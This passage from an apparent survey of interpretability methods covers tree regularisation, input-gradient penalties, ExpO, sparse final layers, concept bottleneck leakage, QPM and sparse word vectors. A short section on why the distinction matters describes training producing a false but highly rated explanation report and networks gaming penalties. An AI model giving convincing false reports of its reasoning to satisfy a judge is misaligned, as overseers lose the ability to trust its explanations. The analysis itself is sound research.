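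In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) wanted networks whose decisions a person could work through by hand. A person can do this with a small decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Their method, tree regularisation, fits a tree to the network's predictions and adds the tree's average path length, which is the average number of tests per input, to the loss. The penalty is low if a short tree can imitate the network.

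The path length of a fitted tree can jump when the network's weights change slightly, just as a count of nonzero weights can. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used that smooth estimate in the loss. The penalty therefore relies on two approximations, because the tree approximates the first network's predictions and the second network estimates the tree's path length.

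Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a synthetic task, tree-regularised networks reached an AUC of about 0.9 with an average path of 10 questions, while networks with L1 or L2 penalties needed more than 25 questions to reach the same AUC. In records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, tree regularisation gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than L1 or L2 penalties did when paths were 2 to 10 questions long.

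An expert on sepsis treatment found the trees useful. The tree that predicted the need for a ventilator used sensible measures of breathing. The tree that predicted deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients with no organ failure, which prompted ideas about what was missing from the data.

However, the trees agreed with their networks on only 81 to 93 percent of test cases, depending on the outcome. In the remaining cases, a doctor who followed the tree would get a different prediction from the network's. The comparison with L1 and L2 penalties also measured path length, which only tree regularisation had trained the networks to reduce. Two years later, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, conceded that a single tree often can't predict well for all inputs, and used separate trees for different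 regions of the input space.

**Approved reasons.** Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised reliance on the wrong parts of the input. A person marks the parts that shouldn't matter. The penalty uses input gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly:

error on the labels + λ₁ Σ (input gradients in marked parts)² + λ₂ Σ (weights)².

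In one test, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the shade was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so every 3 had a shade of 180. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6 percent of the training images right but 55 percent of the test images, because it had learned to rely on the squares. When the researchers marked the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96 percent, the level for normal digits.

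A penalty of this kind can change what a network computes, not just how its explanation looks. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but penalising the corners in about 5 percent of the training images was enough to make them learn the other rule.

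*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduces ExpO, which trains networks so that a linear model can approximate them near each input. ExpO samples points near a training input, fits a linear model to the network's predictions there, and adds the mean squared error of the fit to the loss. If a network computes x² and the samples are −1, 0 and 1, its predictions are 1, 0 and 1. The best straight line is flat at 2/3, so the penalty is about 0.22. For a network that computes 3x, the penalty is zero because a line fits its predictions exactly.

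Plumb and colleagues then explained the trained networks with separate tools that also fit linear models. Training with ExpO reduced the error of those explanations by at least about 25 percent, and often by more than half, while accuracy stayed level or improved slightly. For one house in a housing dataset, the explanation of an ordinary network had 11 coefficients that were nonzero when rounded to one decimal place, and the explanation of an ExpO network had 7. The explanation became sparser even though ExpO has no term for sparsity and didn't restrict the network's weights. In a user study, people also found it easier to work out how to change the prediction of an ExpO network.

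The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) describes a more ambitious proposal to train a system to output both an answer and a report that helps its operator evaluate the answer. It also raises the question of when a system should give the most informative report possible, even if this makes its decisions less accurate. Reports could cover behaviour that is far too complicated for a decision tree or a linear model, but their quality would depend on the person or system that scores them.

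### Why keep the two apart?

One argument for the distinction is that it affects how far an explanation can be trusted on new inputs. A zero weight is zero for every input, including photos unlike those in training. A low tree penalty means only that an imitation of the network was simple on the inputs used to measure it, and a low ExpO penalty means only that an imitation was accurate on those inputs.

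The other argument is that training on a measure of explanation can improve the score without improving the explanations, because training favours any change that lowers the loss. Suppose a bus classifier actually relies on the grey road beneath the bus, and a judge rates its reports of what it used. A true report, "grey road", gets 0.4 because the reason seems poor, while a false report, "wheels and a row of windows", gets 0.9. Unless the judge can check what the classifier used, training will favour the false report, and more training will make it more convincing.

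Ross and colleagues added grey squares to images of digits, in ten shades that revealed the digit during training, and penalized the network's input gradients in the squares. A network could in principle avoid this penalty and still read every digit from the squares alone. Its output would have to stay flat around each of the ten shades and change sharply between them, so that the gradients in the squares were zero on every training image. Their networks evidently didn't do this, since their accuracy recovered on squares with random shades. But the researchers could run that test only because they had added the squares themselves. With an unknown flaw in real data, a low penalty would be weaker evidence that the network ignored the flaw.

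The Future of Life Institute also warns that an "explanatory function may become gameable". Its concern is outsiders who exploit a system's transparency, but gaming can also happen during training without any outsider.

By contrast, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained their sparse models only to predict text, under a limit on the number of weights, and measured the size of the circuits afterwards. Because circuit size was not part of the training objective, small circuits are independent evidence that sparsity simplified the computation. Short trees are weaker evidence in the case of tree regularisation, because the network was trained to have them. The sepsis expert's opinion is independent evidence there, since it had no part in the loss.

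This protection is incomplete, because researchers also choose between designs. If they train twenty sparse models and publish the one with the neatest circuits, some of that neatness may be an artifact of how they measured it. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure in training, because a person only picks one of twenty finished models, while training adjusts every weight over thousands of steps to improve the score.

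Putting sparsity in the objective also has advantages. It can target the property that a user needs, and it works with ordinary networks. Tree regularisation increased the average training time per pass through the speech data by only about 4 percent over an L2 penalty, because Wu and colleagues updated the second network once every 25 passes. A soft penalty also tolerates a designer's mistakes, which an architectural limit does not. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over a hard limit because people mark inputs imprecisely, and deleting everything marked could remove useful information.

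Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with an architectural approach, the self-explaining neural network, which has a built-in structure for producing explanations. When they raised the ExpO penalty until the two networks were equally accurate, the ExpO network was much more interpretable by their measures. As with tree regularisation, those measures were close to what ExpO had been trained to optimise.

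### Where the distinction comes under strain

#### Sparsity penalties are in the loss too

The L1 and L0 penalties are terms in the loss, like the penalty on path length. Louizos and colleagues call the two parts of their formula the "error loss" and the "complexity loss". But the position of a term in the training code is a poor test of whether sparsity belongs to the architecture or the objective. By that test, these penalties would change the objective and keeping only the largest weights would change the architecture, although both methods can turn the same network into the same sparse network.

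The position can also be a matter of choice. Soft thresholding with t = 0.5 is equivalent to

ReLU(w − 0.5) − ReLU(−w − 0.5).

For w = −1.2, this gives 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, as before. A programmer can apply the formula to weights during training, as part of an L1 method, or put it in a layer and apply it to activations whenever the model runs. Most people would call using it in a layer an architectural choice, even though the arithmetic is the same.

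#### When a penalty equals a limit

Mathematicians often treat penalties and limits as two ways to write the same problem. Ji and colleagues, for example, write the L1 method as a limit on the sum of absolute values, while other researchers write it as a penalty. The two forms give the same result for soft thresholding. A threshold of 0.5 turns (2.0, −1.2, 0.3, 0.1) into (1.5, −0.7, 0, 0), whose absolute values add up to 2.2. This is also the closest list to the original among all those whose absolute values add up to at most 2.2.

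One direction of the argument holds in general. Suppose w minimises the task loss plus a penalty, and its penalised quantity equals c. Then w also minimises the task loss among all solutions whose penalised quantity is at most c. Any such solution has a penalty no larger than w's, so if its task loss were lower, its total would be lower too, and w would not be the minimum.

The other direction, replacing a limit with a penalty, holds under mild conditions for convex problems, where the shape of the loss and the limit makes every local minimum a global one. It can fail for other problems. Suppose the lowest error a model can reach is 10 with no weights, 9 with one weight and 4 with two, because the two weights work well only together. With a penalty of λ per weight, the totals are 10, 9 + λ and 4 + 2λ. One weight beats none only if λ is below 1, and beats two only if λ is above 5. No λ meets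 both conditions, so no penalty per weight gives the model with one weight, although a limit of one weight does.

A sparsity penalty and a sparsity limit can lead to different networks because neither the training loss nor the count of nonzero weights is convex. In practice, training also doesn't find the best solution with either method. Keeping only the largest weights can discard important ones, since a small weight on a strong activation may matter more than a large weight on a weak one. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't determine whether sparsity is part of the architecture or of the objective.

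#### Sparsity measures can be gamed

Training can also reduce an L1 penalty on activations without making them sparser. Suppose two units have activations of 2.0 and 1.5, and the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0, and the L1 norm of the activations is 3.5. If training divides both activations by 10 and multiplies both weights by 10, the sum is still 5.0. The L1 norm falls to 0.35, but both activations are still nonzero. ReLU networks can always do this, because scaling a unit's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number.

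Designers can prevent this by also limiting the size of the weights, or by counting the active units directly, since a count doesn't change when the activations shrink. A measure of the computation isn't automatically safe from gaming, but an exact count leaves no gap between the measure and the thing measured, so a model with 20 nonzero weights can't use 200 connections.

#### A sparse model may still be unreadable

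A network with few connections can still be hard to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report that some concepts in their models remain spread over several units that also have other functions, and they describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's short rules failed for most nonzero weights, even in sparse models. They observe that one weight may contribute to many circuits in different ways, so a description that fits it in one task can be wrong in another.

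Researchers who trained on explanations were even more critical. Wu and colleagues point out that L1 and similar penalties come with "no guarantee" of better interpretability. In their simplest test, which had two inputs, no strength of L1 or L2 penalty produced networks that both predicted well and had short trees. Strong penalties produced straight class boundaries, which were simple but inaccurate. Plumb and colleagues likewise found that standard L1 and L2 penalties had no effect on their measures of interpretability.

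These results are good evidence that an ordinary penalty on the weights doesn't make a network's behaviour easier to imitate. They are weaker evidence about whether its parts are easier to read. A person could trace every connection in a sparse network even if its output curves too sharply for a linear model to imitate well. Neither study examined individual units, or networks with as few connections per unit as OpenAI's. But the critics are right that a count of weights does not measure understanding, even if the count is treated as part of the architecture.

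### Which test makes "architectural" defensible?

Surveys of the field mostly divide methods differently. Ji and colleagues group regularisers, which are penalties in the loss, with structural features as ways to build interpretability in. Gao, Meng and colleagues go further in their 2026 survey, where they ask whether a model's readable parts lie on the path of the computation. One of their five principles of intrinsic design is "latent sparsity induction", which explicitly includes training objectives such as L0. They can therefore count a loss term as part of a model's design.

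Their test separates most of the methods here well. Editing a weight in a sparse network can change its output, whereas editing or deleting the decision tree from tree regularisation has no effect on the network.

| Method | What training limits or scores | Does the readable part help produce the output? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L0 penalty on weights | size or number of weights | yes |
| Keeping the largest weights | number of weights | yes |
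| Top-k activation function | number of active units | yes |
| Tree regularisation | length of an imitating tree | no |
| Right for the Right Reasons | sensitivity to marked inputs | no separate readable part |
| ExpO | error of a local linear imitation | no |
| Report for an overseer | rating of the report | not necessarily |

But the test alone doesn't justify the label "architectural". Every unit in a dense network also lies on the path of the computation, so the test is useful only if someone has already found the parts readable. Parts can also pass the test while explaining only a fraction of the output. Gao, Meng and colleagues count some concept bottleneck models as intrinsic even though these have a side channel, a second route by which unnamed information reaches the output. If the named concepts contribute 0.6 to a score and the side channel contributes 2.4, editing the concepts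 changes the score, so the model passes, but an explanation in terms of the concepts leaves out four fifths of the score.

The finished model is a better basis for classifying a sparsity method. The method is architectural if it imposes an exact limit on the model's computation, and if anyone can verify that limit from the weights or the rules of the layers, without test inputs or a judge. It doesn't matter whether a penalty or a hard limit produced the zeros during training. After an L1 or L0 penalty has set a weight to zero, an engineer can delete the connection without changing the output for any input. The remaining network has a smaller architecture in the ordinary sense and no longer depends on the penalty.

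The criterion excludes penalties that leave many small but nonzero weights, as L2 does, and gates that fade values without removing them. The method of Ross and colleagues doesn't meet it either, because low gradients on training images don't guarantee that the marked inputs have no effect on other images. Removing all connections from the corners of the digit images would meet the criterion, but it might discard part of a digit.

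The way training imposes sparsity matters more for activations than for weights, because a zero weight stays zero after the penalty is removed. A penalty on activations makes few units active on the training data, but an unusual input might still activate hundreds. A top-k layer keeps to its limit on every input, because the limit is part of the function it computes. By this criterion, the sparsity of a top-k layer is architectural, while sparsity that comes only from a penalty is learned, even though the ReLU in such a network is part of its architecture.

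## What does a sparse final layer explain?

Weight sparsity is easiest to apply in the last layer of a network. If most of that layer's weights are zero, each class's score is a sum of few enough terms to read, and the layers below can stay dense.

Take the class "ballplayer" in a classifier whose last layer reads from 2,048 units, and suppose that only five of its weights are nonzero. With invented numbers, the score for one photo might be:

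| What the unit responds to | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| helmet | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| chain-link fence | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| glove | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| bare earth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| water | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The products add up to 5.7. The fence added as much to the score as the helmet, which is worrying because a fence is not part of a ballplayer. Without the fence, "ballplayer" would have scored only 3.3 and lost to a runner-up class that scored 4.0 without using the fence unit. Any other photo that activates the fence unit this strongly would get the same 2.4 points toward "ballplayer".

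The sum doesn't show how the layers below computed 3.0 for the fence, or whether "chain-link fence" accurately describes that unit.

### Refitting the last layer of a trained network

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the dense last layer of trained networks with a sparse one and left everything else unchanged. They recorded the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, rescaled each unit's activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and fitted a linear classifier to them with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties. Without rescaling, the penalties would favour units with large activations, because those units need only small weights.

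At the strongest penalty, every weight is zero. As the penalty weakens in steps, more weights become nonzero, until the layer is dense. Statisticians call the resulting series of classifiers the regularisation path, and a user can pick any classifier on it. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5 percent of the best. Existing programs couldn't compute such paths for large networks, so the team wrote one that can do it in hours on a single graphics processor for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photos in 1,000 classes.

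A dense last layer for ImageNet has about two million weights, or 2,048 per class. Wong and colleagues found that 20 to 30 per class were enough to stay close to the original accuracy. They also tested how well each layer did when it could use only its largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text:

| Task | Dense, all weights | Dense, largest only | Sparse, all weights | Sparse, largest only |
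|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Photos of ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

Sparsity lowered scores by one or two points in most of these tasks and by six for the photos of places, but it improved the detector of insults. The columns for the largest weights show that when the layer is dense, a short list of "most important" units can leave out nearly everything the model relies on. On sentiment, the dense layer did little better than guessing with only its five largest weights, and it still scored 91.3 percent without them.

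Wong and colleagues used two post-hoc tools to find out what a unit responds to. LIME finds the words or image patches that most affect the unit, and feature visualisation generates an artificial image that activates it strongly. For the class "quill", the sparse layer's units seemed to respond to a feathery texture and to the glass bottle behind the quill. Artificial images generated from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, so the main examples come from networks trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of their input, which tend to produce more natural-looking images.

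### Finding shortcuts and explaining errors

Wong and colleagues wanted to help designers find unexpected behaviour. Their best example involves two toxic-comment detectors built on BERT, an early language model. The first was already known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. A sparse last layer made this easy to see, because such words made up 27 percent of the word clouds for the units that signalled toxicity.

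Other researchers had trained the second detector to remove this bias. In its sparse layer, identity words now counted as evidence against toxicity and made up 43 percent of the word clouds for the relevant units. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had classified correctly. The prediction changed to non-toxic 74.4 percent of the time.

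They did similar tests with photos. After crowd workers had described what the units responded to, the researchers added a chain-link fence to one photo and water to another. The sparse classifier then labelled the first photo "ballplayer" and the second "snorkel".

The short sum also helps explain individual errors. For more than 30 percent of the ImageNet photos that the sparse classifier got wrong, setting a single unit to zero corrected the answer. Crowd workers who didn't know the classes involved found that unit's pattern in about 71 percent of the misclassified photos, compared with 17 percent for a randomly chosen unit. So the unit had usually responded to something in the photo, and the problem was its weight in the class score.

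All these findings are about the network with its new last layer. They are only hypotheses about the original network, because its dense layer may combine the same units differently. Adding the word "christianity" changed the original detector's prediction in 62.2 percent of cases, so the hypothesis was right in that case, though the effect was weaker than with the new layer.

### Units with names

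Someone still has to work out what each of these units responds to. Concept bottleneck models avoid this step because their last layer takes its input from units that predict named concepts. The first such models needed people to label the concepts in every training image. In 2023, Oikarinen and colleagues published the label-free concept bottleneck model, which uses a language model to list visual properties for each class. Its concept units are trained to agree with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and its last layer is sparse.

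In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) pointed out that some of the concepts this produces, such as "loud music", can't appear in a photo, and that the predicted concepts often didn't match the image. Their model also starts with a list from a language model, but an object detector then searches the training images for each item and draws a box around it. The method discards concepts that the detector never finds with enough confidence, and trains the concept units on the rest. They fit the sparse last layer with Wong and colleagues' solver.

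The more serious problem is leakage, which means that the concept units carry information other than the concepts they are named after. Suppose the layer below contains two useful numbers, w for wheels and f for fur, and two concept units compute meaningless mixtures of them:

"loud music" = 2w + f  
"location" = w + f

The last layer can subtract the second from the first and get w exactly. It then recognises buses well, and the explanation is that the photo has a lot of loud music and little location.

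Srivastava and colleagues proved that this works in general. Let the layer below have d numbers, let k concept units each compute a random weighted sum of them, and let w now stand for the weight vector of any linear classifier on the original d numbers. A classifier that reads only the random concepts can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²  if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

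where λ_max is the largest variance of the d numbers in any direction. With 512 numbers, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 bring it to zero. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a large set of concepts means anything.

### Why few weights reduce leakage

Undoing a mixture takes extra weights, which is why Lachapelle and colleagues could use sparse weights to favour true factors over mixed ones. The same reasoning applies to leakage. In a real network, each random concept mixes hundreds of numbers, and undoing the mixture exactly can take hundreds of weights. Limiting the number of weights should therefore hurt meaningless concepts more than meaningful ones.

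Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a standard for comparing models, the number of effective concepts, or NEC. It is the average number of nonzero weights per class. If three classes have 3, 5 and 7 nonzero weights, the NEC is 5. To reach a chosen NEC, they weaken the penalty until the count is about right and then remove the smallest surplus weights. At an NEC of 5, they measured these accuracies:

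| Images and underlying network | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| 200 bird species, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| 200 bird species, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

ResNets are a common family of image classifiers, and the number in each name is its layer count. In the first three rows, random concepts do worst, as expected from the argument. In the last row, they beat the label-free model by 15 points, even with only five weights per class. This is consistent with the theorem, which only gives an upper limit on the error of random concepts. It can show that a large number of them is enough, but not that a small number is insufficient. Training also selects the five for each class from 512 random concepts, and some of those will happen to suit a given species.

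A low NEC also lets a few concepts account for most of a model's decisions, which matches what Wong and colleagues found with the largest weights. Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights per class from models that classify the bird photos. This changed only 0.12 percent of VLG-CBM's decisions, because it had been trained to an NEC of 5. It changed 49 percent of the decisions of the label-free model, which had no such limit. Showing users only the top five concepts of an unrestricted model is therefore often misleading.

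Later papers also report accuracy at a fixed number of concepts, which shows how much accuracy models lose when explanations are kept short. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 34.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than double its baseline but far below an ordinary classifier. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at an NEC of about 30 and finds that simply making the standard model sparse works poorly.

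### Leakage that sparsity doesn't stop

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that information about the class leaks into VLG-CBM's concept labels. To save work, its object detector checks for a concept only in images of classes for which the language model listed it. If "curved beak" is listed for a single species, only photos of that species get the label, and the unit can learn to recognise the species instead of the beak. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the model still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network on the bird photos, with only one or two concepts per prediction.

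Limiting the number of weights does not prevent leakage. A unit that already encodes the class needs only one weight, which makes the explanation as sparse as possible but also the least informative. Leakage also accounts for part of VLG-CBM's lead in the table above. When De Santis and colleagues had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy with about five concepts was 69.1 percent on the bird images.

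They also proposed a different count, the number of contributing concepts, or NCC. NEC counts weights, so with three classes an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, which may be too few if the members of a class look very different. NCC instead counts how many of a score's terms, taken from largest to smallest in absolute value, are needed to reach a given share of the total absolute value, usually 95 percent. The absolute values of the five products for "ballplayer" add up to 6.3. The three largest cover 90 percent and the four largest cover 95 percent, so the count for this photo and class is 4. The NCC is the average of this count over all photos and classes.

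A strict bottleneck can lose information that none of its concepts captures, as Gao, Meng and colleagues point out in their survey of intrinsic methods. De Santis and colleagues therefore took their concepts from an ordinary trained network, using a sparse autoencoder. A language model named each one and marked whether it was present in about 1,000 images. They trained new concept units on those labels, because a name is only a guess about what a unit of the autoencoder responds to. At an NCC of 5, their model reached these accuracies:

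| Images | Ordinary network | Label-free model | Concepts taken from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 58.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

On the birds, real concepts beat random words when the NCC was 3 to 5, but from about 10 upwards, random words did about as well. This is good evidence that sparsity limits leakage, and suggests that the NCC has to be kept low. Random words still scored far above chance at every level, so some leakage remains even at a low NCC.

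### Five units per class

Another group of methods fixes the form of the sum instead of naming concepts in advance. In the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (*QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), each class has exactly five units, every nonzero weight equals 1, and there is no constant term, so the score of a class is the sum of its five activations.

The whole model has only 50 such units, and this second limit matters as much as the first, because a network with unlimited units can devote one to each class. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a publicly available ImageNet network that reaches 66 percent accuracy with a sparse last layer averaging 1.1 units per class. "This is a bus because the bus unit is active" is a very short explanation, but it has the same defect as the leak in VLG-CBM. With 50 units for 200 bird species, each unit has to serve 20 species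 on average, so it can't just detect one of them.

Building a QPM takes three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, with an extra term in the loss that makes its units respond to different parts of the image.
2. Choose 50 units and assign five to each class, so that units correlate strongly with their classes but differ from each other. No two classes may have the same five.
3. Keep these assignments fixed and train the rest of the network further, so that the units adapt to them.

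The third step is the main difference from the method of Wong and colleagues, who left the units unchanged. It has a large effect, as these results for ResNet-50 show. Q-SENN is an earlier model from the same line of work, and CHiQPM (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) is QPM's successor.

| Model | Units per class | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
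| Sparse last layer, units unchanged | 5 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 5 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

With unchanged units, five per class are too few for ImageNet. Once the units can adapt, the loss shrinks from 18 points to about one. (The bird results aren't comparable with those of the concept models above, which used a smaller network.)

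Equal weights make classes easy to compare. In one QPM, Rottweiler and Doberman share four units and differ only in the fifth, which responds to the head. The model should therefore confuse the two breeds when the head is hidden, and it did label a Doberman with a hidden head as a Rottweiler. Few pairs of classes in a QPM are this close, so CHiQPM requires many similar classes to share four of their five units.

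CHiQPM can also output a set of classes when the evidence is too weak to pick one. For a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is hard to see, it outputs a group of black birds that share the units that were active. A user can choose how often the set must contain the right answer. At 88 percent on the bird photos, the sets contain 1.22 species on average, close to the 1.16 of a standard method that gives no explanation. At 95 percent, they contain 9.05, compared with 2.41 for the standard method, so CHiQPM's sets become much less useful when errors have to be rare.

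The number of concepts can also depend on the input. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary classifier, the teacher, and the large pool of concepts in a sparse autoencoder. It adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever best accounts for the remaining disagreement with the teacher. Across six image datasets, it used 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's.

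They then train the last layer to work with any number of concepts from the start of the list, so that it can stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90 percent confidence on one photo of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95 percent on a difficult photo of a polar bear.

### Does this only move the mystery down a layer?

The main objection to all these methods is that they leave the terms of the short sum unexplained. In ResNet-50, the last layer holds about 2 million of some 25 million weights. The other weights, which produce the activations that feed into the last layer, remain dense. Ji and colleagues argue in their survey that an explicit structure of contributions doesn't guarantee that the contributions mean anything, because the values inside it may encode spurious correlations.

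Wong and colleagues avoid part of the objection because they aim only to help designers find faults, not to describe the whole decision process. That is a fair answer for their purposes, since they could discover that "christianity" made toxic comments look harmless without knowing how BERT computes its activations. They used the sparse layer to decide what to test, and the test didn't depend on the explanation being complete. But this approach can only confirm faults that someone thinks to look for, so it can't show that there are no others.

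Concept bottleneck models address this objection by training each unit to predict a named concept. This helps if the units learn the concept itself. In tests by De Santis and colleagues on the bird images, the units ranked images with a concept above images without it 90 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. But the labels came from a language model, and a unit could predict them from something that appears alongside the concept. The researchers concede that there is no systematic way to check this yet, and that concept prediction "remains a black-box".

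Norrenbrock and colleagues admit that QPM's units are polysemantic, like those of other networks, but argue that a unit may still have one meaning among similar classes. Confusing two meanings matters little if they belong to very different classes, since the other four units will separate those classes. In the QPM they examined, one unit was much more active when a cowbird's eye was red. The connection weakened as they included less similar birds, for which the unit also responded to other things. If this pattern is common, eye color can be a sound explanation for why the model chose one cowbird over another, even though the unit is not a general detector of red eyes. So far the evidence comes from a single unit, and the researchers call it anecdotal.

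CHiQPM tries to make the units more specific. In ordinary training, when two classes share all but one of their units, the network learns to tell them apart almost entirely through the unit that differs. That unit then starts responding to anything typical of its class, not only to the red eye. CHiQPM adds a term to the loss that rewards all five units of the correct class equally and discourages the rest. On the bird photos, this raised a score for how closely units follow human-labeled attributes from 3.0 to 3.8, with no loss of accuracy. The loss doesn't use those attributes, so the improvement isn't just a result of training on the labels used for scoring.

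Stammer and colleagues argue that a small set of concepts at least makes checking practical. A person can review a few dozen names. An automated system can also test each concept by editing images to see what changes the unit's response, which would be impractical for thousands of concepts. Their method doesn't remove the teacher's mistakes, though. If the teacher recognises ballplayers by fences, the selection will favour a concept for fences, because that reduces the disagreement. They expect a person to spot such a shortcut more easily in a short list, but they didn't test this.

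## What happens when activations inside the network are sparse?

A sparse last layer shortens the final sum but doesn't change the layers below it. To make those layers easier to interpret, researchers have also tried making activations sparse in four places: the vectors that represent words, the neurons of language models, the attention that moves information between words, and the choice among many small sub-networks. The results differ by place, partly because making one part of a network sparse can make another part more complex.

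### Word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, learned so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. GloVe and word2vec, two widely used sets, have 300 numbers per word. Each position in the list, or dimension, works like a unit. Nearly every dimension is nonzero for every word.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, looked up the words with the largest values in each dimension. One of the strongest GloVe dimensions for "mathematics" had "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational" at the top, and was also among the strongest for "remote". It is hard to say what a high value in that dimension means.

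One argument for sparsity comes from studies in which people list the properties of things. People name a few characteristic properties and leave out what is absent. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. A readable word vector should therefore have few nonzero entries and no negative ones.

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell had built vectors like this in 2012, called non-negative sparse embeddings. Their method starts from a table of how often words occur together and rebuilds it from a set of patterns, giving each word positive amounts of only a few. The method is similar to the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field used on photos.

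SPINE starts from finished vectors instead. A small network turns each word's 300 numbers into 1,000 activations between 0 and 1, then rebuilds the original numbers from those, which makes it an early relative of today's sparse autoencoders. Training minimises

rebuilding error + Σₕ max(0, mean of zₕ − 0.15)² + average over words of Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ),

where zₕ is the activation of unit h. The middle term penalises units whose average activation over the vocabulary is above 0.15. On its own, it has a loophole. A unit at 0.5 for four words has the same average as a unit at 1 for two words and 0 for the other two, but only the second is sparse. The last term tells them apart, because z(1 − z) is 0.25 at 0.5 and zero at both ends. For the same rebuilding error, adding this term made the activations 22 percent sparser for GloVe and 67 percent sparser for word2vec.

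Subramanian and colleagues measured readability with the *word-intrusion test*. They took the four words with the highest values in a dimension and added an intruder, a word with a low value in that dimension but a high value in some other one. If the four words share a meaning, people should be able to spot the fifth. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority decided. These are the percentages of intruders they found:

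| Starting vectors | Dense originals | Earlier sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, so the dimensions of the dense vectors were close to meaningless for the workers. The vectors in the middle column come from sparse coding with an L1 penalty. They have 1,000 dimensions, like those in the last column, but people could interpret far fewer of them, so sparsity was evidently not enough by itself to make the dimensions interpretable.

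The comparison somewhat favours SPINE. The team chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score for how well a dimension's top words belong together, which is close to what the test measures. For the earlier method, they used the settings its developers recommended, which had been chosen for a different task.

In simple text classifiers, SPINE's sparse vectors did better than the original GloVe vectors at classifying sentiment (72.4 against 71.4 percent) and at sorting questions by type (88.2 against 82.8 percent). They were slightly worse at matching human ratings of how similar two words are. With 2,000 or more dimensions, the vectors became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks dropped severely.

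The word-intrusion test has since become the usual one for word vectors, according to *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), in which SPINE did about as well as a newer method with 4,708 dimensions. But the test covers only the top few words of each dimension and doesn't measure how many dimensions a reader must consider for one word. When activations are near 0 or 1, SPINE's target of 0.15 allows about 150 of the 1,000 dimensions to be active for a typical word, which is a lot to read even if each dimension has a clear meaning.

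### Neurons in language models

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Many neurons in the feedforward layers are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

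Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this by changing only the activation function. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's sum by a share:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

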